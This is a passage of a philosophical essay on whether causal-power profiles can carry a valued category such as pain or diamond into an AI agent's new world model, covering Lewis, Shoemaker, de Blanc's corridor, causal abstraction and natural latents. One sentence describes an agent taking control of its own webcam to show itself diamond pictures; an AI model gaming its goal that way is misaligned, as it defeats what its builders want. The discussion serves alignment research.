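Colour vision may provide a difficult case for her. Block described it to Carroll and credited it to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. People tell red from green mainly with two kinds of cone cell in the eye, each of which normally has its own pigment. One genetic condition puts the first pigment in both kinds, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either condition alone makes a person red-green colour-blind. Someone with both would have the two pigments swapped and could tell red from green. On certain assumptions about how the cones connect to the rest of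 the visual system, this person would see red things the way others see green ones, but would behave much like anyone else.

If those assumptions are true, a large difference in experience makes almost no difference to behaviour. This doesn't refute Wilson, because the two experiences could still have different effects inside the brain. But the agent could tell the experiences apart only if the profile included those effects.

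The same is true of pain. If Wilson is right that a complete list of pain's powers captures how it feels, then anything with every power on that list hurts, but it doesn't follow that {a, b} is the complete list. All six microstates differ in their powers, so her thesis is compatible with any pattern of feeling among them, including one in which m1 hurts and m6 does not. The agent can conclude from her thesis that some profile would be correct, provided the listed powers are fine-grained enough, but not which one.

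### Mad pain

Lewis invented the standard example of chauvinism in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). He imagined a madman who feels pain just as we do, but whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't groan or writhe, and he doesn't want the pain to stop. The rule R(M) excludes the madman under any profile that contains *a* or *b*.

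Lewis's solution was to ask what a state *typically* does. As *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* puts it, someone is in pain if and only if they are in a state that plays the pain role in normal members of their kind. Lewis compared this to a faulty pocket calculator that has 7 stored in its memory but can't display it. The calculator is still in the state that makes normal calculators of its model display 7. Likewise, the madman is in the state that makes most people groan.

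This also helps with broken and immature members of a kind. A corkscrew with a snapped screw cannot draw corks, but others of its design can. The profile {a, b, c} excluded the burnt baby in m2 because the baby was too young to learn from the burn. The baby counts as being in pain if the agent groups its state with the adult's and looks at what that state does in most humans, but not if the agent compares the baby only with other newborns, none of whom learn.

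The verdict depends on which population the agent uses. Lewis listed four considerations for choosing one. The population should perhaps be our own, since "pain" is our word. The creature should belong to the population and not be exceptional within it. The population should also be a natural kind, such as a species. These considerations can conflict, and Lewis gave no formula for combining them.

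If "normal" means "most", whether someone is in pain can also depend on the size of the population. Suppose that a neural state makes 60 people cry out and another 40 snap their fingers. All 100 are in pain when they are in that state, because it plays the pain role in most of them. If the finger-snappers then have 30 children who resemble them, they form a majority of 70 in a population of 130. The state no longer plays the pain role in most members, so a man's pain could end because other people had children. Counting past generations could prevent this, but then two physically identical people with different ancestors might differ in whether they were in pain.

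The agent also has to say what counts as the same state in different people. Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper, objects that Lewis defines facts about individuals by what is statistically normal, even though individuals could swap states without changing what is normal. For example, if a neural state N makes all 1,000 people in a population cry out, we can define a state N\* that is N in everyone except Ann, and being relaxed in Ann. N\* plays the pain role in the other 999, so Ann counts as being in pain whenever she is relaxed. N\* is plainly contrived, but to reject it the agent needs a prior account of which groupings of microstates are natural. Elliott does not think the problem is a reason to abandon this kind of functionalism.

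An agent could reasonably leave out the madman, though leaving out the baby would be harder to justify. Strict functionalists deny that the madman is in pain, so he is not a clear case that a test must get right. An agent that wants to reduce pain because creatures want to be rid of it also has less reason to help him.

### Accepting a share of the powers

Another way to include the baby is to require only some of the powers in the profile. Suppose the profile is {a, b, c} and two of the three are enough. The realizer set is then m1, m2, m3, m4 and m6. This includes the burnt adult and the burnt baby and excludes m5, in which a creature cries out but neither pulls away nor learns. If everyone agrees about those cases, two is the only threshold that fits them, because requiring all three excludes the baby and requiring only one admits m5.

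Clear cases therefore fix the threshold here, but only for one way of counting powers. The agent could split *a* into pulling away from heat and pulling away from cold, with the results for each creature as in the earlier table. It could also split *b* into wincing and crying out, if every creature that has *b* can do both. The microstates would then have these shares of the profile:

| Microstate | Original three powers | *a* split in two | *b* split in two |
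|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| m2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| m3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| m4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| m5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| m6 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

If the agent requires two thirds of the powers, splitting *a* excludes the baby. If it requires only half, splitting *b* admits m5, though the creatures' abilities don't change in either case.

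Weights could prevent this. When the agent splits a power, it could divide the original weight equally between the two halves. But it would have to know which powers are halves of one power and which are separate, and decide whether crying out should weigh as much as learning. A threshold doesn't help the madman, because he has none of the three powers.

### Wet matches and butter knives

The rule can also leave out realizers because properties interfere with one another. Shoemaker assumed that a combination of properties has all the powers of the properties it combines. McLaughlin, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the counterexample of a wet match. Striking a match helps to light it only if the match is dry, so being a struck match has a causal feature that being a struck, wet match lacks. By Shoemaker's definition, the second property therefore does not realize the first, even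 though a struck, wet match is a struck match.

McLaughlin used the case to correct Shoemaker's claim that, without a special restriction, his definition makes every conjunction realize its conjuncts. The case also shows how an agent can go wrong when building a profile. Suppose struck matches have the power to light and wet things have the power to drip. An agent that looks for struck, wet matches by adding these powers together will look for things that both light and drip, so it will reject every struck, wet match because wet matches don't light.

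Gibb makes a similar point with Shoemaker's own example of the knife. Being knife-shaped confers the power to cut wood if the object is made of steel, but being knife-shaped and made of butter does not, because nothing can be made of butter and steel at once. Shoemaker replied in correspondence that the butter knife does have this conditional power but can never use it. He argued that if something knife-shaped and made of butter were also made of steel, it would cut wood.

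Gibb answers that on the usual theory of such conditionals, this one is true only because its "if" clause is impossible. With the same "if" clause, it would be equally true that the steel butter knife could turn the whole world invisible. Anyone who counts the first as a power has to count the second too, and we could then learn very little about things from their powers.

Interference can also make the rule too generous. Gibb describes a circuit with three switches. Switch A can be in position 1 or 2, B in position 3 or 4, and C in position 5 or 6. The yellow, green and red bulbs light as follows:

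| Property of the circuit | Yellow bulb | Green bulb | Red bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 1 | if C is in 5 | if B is in 3 and C is in 5 | no |
| B in 4 | if A is in 2 and C is in 5 | no | if A is in 2 and C is in 5 |
| A in 1 and B in 4 | if C is in 5 | no | no |

The combination in the last row has only one of these powers, and having A in position 1 is enough to provide it. By the subset definition, having A in position 1 therefore realizes having A in position 1 *and* B in position 4, even though B could be in position 3. An agent that used this profile to find circuits with both settings would admit circuits with B in the wrong position.

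A subset theorist can object that the table omits some powers. For example, if someone added a battery and a conductor between the red and yellow bulbs, having B in 4 would light the red bulb. Gibb responds by adding a strip of wood that blocks the conductor to both properties, which removes the extra power. She thinks she can do the same for any other power the critic mentions. This is doubtful, because moving a switch also slightly changes the circuit's gravitational pull, which a strip of wood can't block. A profile that included every power would probably distinguish the two settings, but an agent that can list only a few powers is still likely to make the mistake Gibb describes. Banning these cases would be *ad hoc*, as she says, unless the subset theorist had an independent reason for the ban.

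The lost powers matter most for people who cannot act. Suppose a drug has paralysed a surgical patient whose anaesthetic has failed. The patient is in pain but cannot pull away or cry out. A microstate is a complete configuration of the patient, including the drug, so by Gibb's reasoning it does not confer even the power to cry out *if the drug is absent*. Similarly, being made of butter does not confer the power to cut wood if made of steel. The rule with profile {a, b} therefore excludes the patient.

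The agent could count powers that a thing would have after some change, such as removing the drug or drying the match. It would then have to limit which changes count, because the knife made of butter would cut wood if someone replaced the butter with steel, and a lump of granite would feel a burn if someone rearranged and replaced enough of its atoms to make a person.

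## Can causal powers carry a valued category into a new model of the world?

An agent that has just changed its model of the world has a goal stated in the old model's terms and a new model that lacks those terms. It doesn't start with a table of microstates and their powers. The rule R(M) can help only if the agent can derive, from the goal and the new model, a profile expressed in the new model's terms.

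### De Blanc's corridor

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a formal method for such an agent. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. The old and new models must have the same possible actions and observations.

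The method starts with an old model O₀, a new model O₁, and a function U that gives each state of O₀ its value. It constructs a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the value of the old state that φ sends it to, so the new value function is U∘φ. If φ sends a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

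To find φ, de Blanc adds a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be a true inverse, and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the two models' transition probabilities for an action *x*, and let A₀ and A₁ be their observation probabilities. The aims are:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ is close to T₀ˣ, for every action *x*;
- A₀φ is close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀.

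The first aim is that the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's result there, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures how close the two predictions are using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs of de Blanc's program gave this map:

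| New location | Old location that φ assigns | Value under the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been to stand at old location 2, the same map would give new location 2 a value of 1 and the middle of the corridor a value of about a half. De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original information. That is true of the ends, but it overstates the recovery for the new middle location, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

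He requires, among other things, that the labels on the states make no difference to φ, which is the third of the four requirements for a test of membership. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method compares everything the two models predict, so it doesn't use a power profile.

### Diamonds after nuclear physics

In a harder example, an agent should make as much diamond as possible. LessWrong's *ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent's goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics, and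 its best model of the world no longer contains any type-6 objects.

The result depends on which models the agent can consider. An imaginary version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, can consider only universes of classical atoms. According to LessWrong, it would explain its nuclear experiments by supposing that an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, was simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, so in effect it would care only about carbon atoms that have no parts.

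A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always consisted of a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. LessWrong calls the task of getting an agent to do this the *utility rebinding problem* and says it has no candidate solution, even as a formula. De Blanc's φ is arguably a candidate, though only for small models with fixed actions and observations.

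Even the sensible agent has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old model had no neutrons. LessWrong compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not anyone meant to settle that question. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons.

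### Looking for carbon by its powers

None of the works on realization discussed so far applies the subset account to an agent that changes its model, and de Blanc does not mention the account. The application that follows is therefore a new construction, not a summary of anyone's proposal. It has four steps:

1. Take the category's power profile from the old model.
2. Restate the circumstances and effects of each power in the new model's terms.
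3. Work out which of these powers each microstate has under the new laws.
4. Admit every microstate that has all of them.

Suppose that, in the old model, every carbon atom could bond with four other atoms, form a gas with oxygen at room temperature, and balance about twelve hydrogen atoms on a scale. The agent restates these powers in terms of nuclei and electrons and checks three kinds of atom:

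| Atom | Protons | Neutrons | Bonds with four atoms | Forms a gas with oxygen | Balances about twelve hydrogen atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 | 6 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carbon-14 | 6 | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| Silicon-28 | 14 | 14 | yes | no | no |

If the profile contains only the first power, the agent will count silicon crystals as diamonds. If it contains the first two, the agent will accept both kinds of carbon, in agreement with Arbital. If it contains all three, the agent will accept only carbon-12. Under the old model, the agent had no reason to leave out the third power, since every carbon atom in that model had the same weight.

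One reason to exclude carbon-14 is that it is radioactive. Half of the atoms in a carbon-14 diamond would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. This matters if the agent wanted diamonds to last, a question that could not have come up under the old model.

The steps work fairly well here, but only because "oxygen", "hydrogen" and "gas", which are also categories from the old model, already had translations. If the agent identifies oxygen by its powers, including the power to form a gas with carbon, it has to identify carbon first, and identifying carbon by its powers requires oxygen. Pain has the same problem, because its effects include wincing, which also has no entry in a model of particles.

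### Kim's circle

Kim made a related complaint about the subset account in an email that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini published in a blog post, *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*. Piccinini had asked whether the account escapes Kim's argument that mental properties either reduce to physical ones or cause nothing. Kim answered that it looked like an attempt to solve a substantive problem by definition, and that the argument goes round "in a small circle". To show that a physical property P realizes a mental property M, one must show that M's powers are among P's. Those powers include causing physical events, so one must first show that M can cause physical events, which was the original problem.

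Piccinini replied that he liked the account for independent reasons, because it makes better sense of scientific explanations at different levels than the view that higher-level properties are identical to lower-level ones. In a comment on the post, Alex Skiles called Kim's criticism a little unfair. He said Shoemaker and Wilson were trying to show that if mental states have physical effects, those effects do not all have two competing causes, and were not trying to explain how mental states can have such effects.

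Skiles is right about Shoemaker and Wilson, but his defence doesn't help the agent. The agent can assume that pain had effects, because it successfully predicted them using pain in its old model. It doesn't know which powers in the new model are the old ones. To check whether a neural state has pain's power to produce wincing, it must recognize that power among the state's effects on particles, which requires part of the missing translation. Skiles's own complaint about the account is closer to the agent's difficulty. He thinks its defenders have said little about what makes a power of one property identical with a power of another, and that it is "an article of faith" that an analysis will allow properties to share powers in the way they need.

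### When the laws have changed

The old and new models also disagree about the laws of nature, but Wilson compares powers only relative to a single set of laws. Suppose the old profile of carbon included the power to survive any collision in one piece, since atoms in the old model had no parts. No nucleus has this power, so the rule R(M) would return an empty set, and the agent would conclude that there had never been any carbon.

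Shoemaker's proposal to count the laws as part of the realizer might seem to help. An agent could follow it by listing the powers of each pair (*x*, *L*) of a microstate and a set of laws. Pow(*x*, *L*) would be the set of powers that *x* has under *L*, and the agent would admit the pair as a realizer if this set included the whole profile.

An agent that is unsure which laws are true can use this notation to keep a separate list for each possibility. But the notation doesn't specify when a power under the old laws is the same as a power under the new ones. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker's book assumes only that a property has its causal profile in the actual world and in worlds with the same laws. The old model does not describe such a world. The problem is worse under his causal theory of properties. If a property has its powers essentially, a property with the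 old profile cannot exist where nothing survives every collision, so the agent would have valued something impossible.

A better reply is that the laws never changed and the agent was wrong about them. The lumps of carbon it handled before its discovery already consisted of nuclei and electrons, and they had whatever powers the true laws gave them. The agent can therefore discard the old profile and work out the powers of those lumps under the laws it now accepts. This avoids the empty set, but the agent has to find the lumps in its new model and decide which of their powers to keep.

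### Defining the categories together

If carbon and oxygen each help define the other, the agent can look for both at once using a technique Lewis adapted from Ramsey. It searches the new model for things that stand in all the relations the old model describes.

De Blanc's corridor is small enough to try this by hand. The old model makes twelve claims about its four locations: where each location leads if the agent moves left (four claims), where each leads if it moves right (four) and what the agent sees at each (four). The agent must choose four of the five new locations to play the old roles. No choice makes all twelve claims true. The best possible score is ten, and five choices achieve it:

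| New locations that play old 1, 2, 3 and 4 | False claims about moves | False claims about observations | Where the agent wants to stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | one step from the right end |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 0 | right end |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 | right end |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 | right end |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | right end |

Joint definition therefore leaves a tie between choices that imply different goals. De Blanc mentions standing one step from the right end as a conceivable but slightly implausible answer, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Counting true claims gives no reason to reject that answer.

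### Anchoring categories in observations

The tie matters less if the agent keeps every claim about what it sees. That leaves the three middle rows of the table, and in all of them the agent should stand at the right end. The rows still differ on old locations 2 and 3, but this agent doesn't care about those.

Observations are a natural anchor because they stay the same when the agent's model changes. A camera produces the same images whether the agent thinks the world consists of atoms or of quantum fields. But the agent should not value the images themselves. An agent that wanted pictures of diamonds could take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures (LessWrong). De Blanc similarly rejects goals defined by a reward signal, because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders want.

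LessWrong suggests tying the goal to "the causes of pictures of diamonds" instead. This directs the agent towards things outside the camera, but a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the lamp that lit the stone and the person who pointed the camera. Some pictures that appear to show diamonds also show only cut glass. LessWrong recommends that the agent ask its programmers when several candidates fit, but it might have trouble identifying the programmers in a model that contains only quantum fields.

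For pain, the observable anchors are injuries and winces, and the agent cares about something in between. If it can locate some creatures that everyone agreed were in pain and work out their powers under the new laws, it can use the powers they share as its profile.

### Two worlds

The result depends on which creatures the agent located, and this can change what the agent does. Suppose it must choose between two worlds. World A contains four creatures in m6, and world B contains three in m1. In the table of six microstates, m1 has the powers *a*, *b* and *c*, m2 has *a*, *b* and *d*, and m6 has *a*, *b* and *e*. Each creature in pain counts as 1.

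| Cases the agent learned from | Profile | Total for world A | Total for world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | {a, b, c} | 0 | 3 |
| m1 and m2 | {a, b} | 4 | 3 |

An agent that learned only from the burnt adult in m1 will choose world A, because it thinks nobody there is in pain. If it had also located the burnt baby in m2, it would choose world B, which has one fewer creature in pain. An agent that wanted more of a category with these profiles, as the diamond-maker wants more diamond, would choose B in the first case and A in the second. In both examples, one extra observation reverses the choice, though the agent's goal and its physics stay the same.

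The agent could hedge. If it gives the longer profile a probability *p*, the expected number of creatures in pain is 4(1 − *p*) in world A and 3 in world B, so it should choose A when *p* is above a quarter. LessWrong advises asking the programmers instead of averaging over candidate meanings, especially when those meanings imply different strategies. That is good advice if the programmers know the answer. If they disagree about whether a creature in m6 is in pain, the agent will need a probability that the causal powers do not supply.

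### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a version of the same problem. They have a complete low-level description of a network and want to know whether it carries out some simpler procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer with a condition on interventions, which are changes that someone makes to a system from outside. Let *L* be the low-level model and *H* the high-level one. Let τ translate low-level states into high-level states, and let ω translate interventions. The condition is:

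τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)) for every permitted intervention *i*

Intervening on the low-level system and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model.

For the agent, *H* would be the old model and *L* the new one. Suppose that in the old model injury causes pain and pain causes wincing. A translation must identify some low-level change that amounts to removing the pain while leaving the injury, and making that change must stop the wincing. This resembles de Blanc's requirement that each model can simulate the other. The test here is also more demanding than the subset rule, because the translation has to get all the relations among injury, pain and wincing right together.

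Geiger and colleagues let the analyst redescribe the low-level system before grouping its variables, because networks seldom store one idea in one neuron. They discuss an experiment in which researchers had trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of different shapes and a pair of different faces show the same relation, because the members of each pair differ. The natural way to do this task is to compare the members of each pair and then compare the two results. The researchers could not find this procedure in the network by sorting neurons into groups, but they found it after rotating the coordinates that describe a layer's activity.

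The method becomes useless if any redescription is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, every procedure is an abstraction of every network. Two of these assumptions are that the network gives the right outputs for the task and that none of its layers loses information about the input.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that could not do the task, which was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The experimenters trained a flexible map to pick out part of a language model's internal state, copied that part from one sentence to another, and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. The match was perfect even for models with random, untrained connections.

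Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of the old worry that every physical system carries out every computation. This is a serious problem for the agent. The theorem holds inputs and outputs fixed, as the agent does with injuries and winces, but leaves everything in between, including pain, open to reinterpretation. With enough freedom to reinterpret, the agent could find "pain" in almost any mechanism that connects injuries to winces.

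Sutter and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover whether a map found from limited data will work on new cases, so the agent could reject maps that fail on creatures it hasn't seen. It could also allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can go wrong too. In its hypothetical example, a language model is given an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Elsewhere in the model, a pattern of activity controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into one apparent feature. Copying that feature between sentences then changes the verb according to the person's gender, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. The paper also reports such "parasite features" in real models, both for grammar and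 for two-digit addition.

An agent could make the same mistake with pain. Suppose injury releases a harmless chemical into the blood, while a nerve that the chemical doesn't affect produces wincing. A map that combined the two would pass tests for pain, and the agent might then treat a drop in the chemical's level as relief.

### Harmless and harmful redescriptions

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider low-level variables that have already been sorted into blocks, one for each high-level concept. They ask a narrower question, which is what redescriptions are certain to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. They prove that the largest such class contains the reversible changes within blocks, followed by any compatible reordering of the variables, provided that the record of which variables belong to which concept changes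 too.

Mixing blocks can do damage even if it loses no information. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a certain animal is in pain and *x*₂ be 1 if it is raining. Someone could replace *x*₁ with *y*₁, which is 1 when exactly one of these is true, and keep *x*₂ as *y*₂. Together, *y*₁ and *y*₂ still determine whether the animal is in pain. But stopping the pain now means making *y*₁ equal to *y*₂, which requires setting *y*₁ to 1 if it is raining and to 0 if it is not. The example comes from Zaghw and colleagues, with pain and rain in place of their unnamed variables.

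The theorem makes the third requirement, that a test not vary with mere redescription, much more definite. But it doesn't provide the blocks, so an agent whose new model contains only particles would first have to know which particles belong to the animal's pain.

Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition of carrying out a computation and doubt that any one further restriction on translations will suit every purpose. They expect the restrictions to depend on what someone wants to explain, especially on which new cases they want to predict. This is sensible for scientists, who can use different translations for different projects, but an agent with one goal has to choose one translation to act on.

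The choice of realizers arises even in simple translations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents two models' descriptions of the world as lists of numbers and defines a *linear ontology translation* as a linear function that turns one model's list into the other's. Suppose the old list contains the number of carbon atoms, and the new one contains separate counts of carbon-12 and carbon-14. If every situation that both models describe contains only carbon-12, adding the two counts and using only the carbon-12 count are both correct translations. The two functions give different results only when carbon-14 is present, such as when someone offers the agent a carbon-14 diamond.

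### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
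- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. It can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are nearly independent.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either observable as his latent. Once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no more information about it, so X₁ satisfies mediation, and X₂ does too by the same argument. Therefore, if every latent that Bob might use determines Alice's, each observable must determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

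The result also holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

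Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make concepts that will carry over to future theories. If Alice is the agent with its old model and Bob is the same agent with its new one, the theorem guarantees that the new model contains the old category, which is what the agent wanted from causal powers. Diamond is a promising case because either half of a crystal is enough to identify the whole. However, the theorem applies only if the two models make the same predictions about the observations. They do for ordinary diamonds, but only the new model predicts that unusually heavy diamonds are possible, so the guarantee doesn't cover the carbon-14 diamond.

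Pain does much worse and fails redundancy by a wide margin. Suppose a creature is equally likely to be in any of the six microstates, and the agent observes whether it pulls away from a burn and whether it cries out. With the profile {a, b}, the creature is in pain in four of the six microstates, so before observing anything the agent has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether it is in pain. Either observation alone still leaves 0.60 bits on average.

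No other variable does better. A variable that either observation could determine must have the same value in m1 and m4, because creatures in both pull away. It must also have the same value in m1 and m5, because creatures in both cry out. The same reasoning covers the other three microstates, so the variable never changes. The two observations are related, since every creature that fails to pull away cries out, and a variable that never changes cannot explain that relation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and these two observations have no exact one.

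The agent could try other observations, such as recordings from two parts of a creature's brain. These might share a natural latent, but that latent could be wakefulness.
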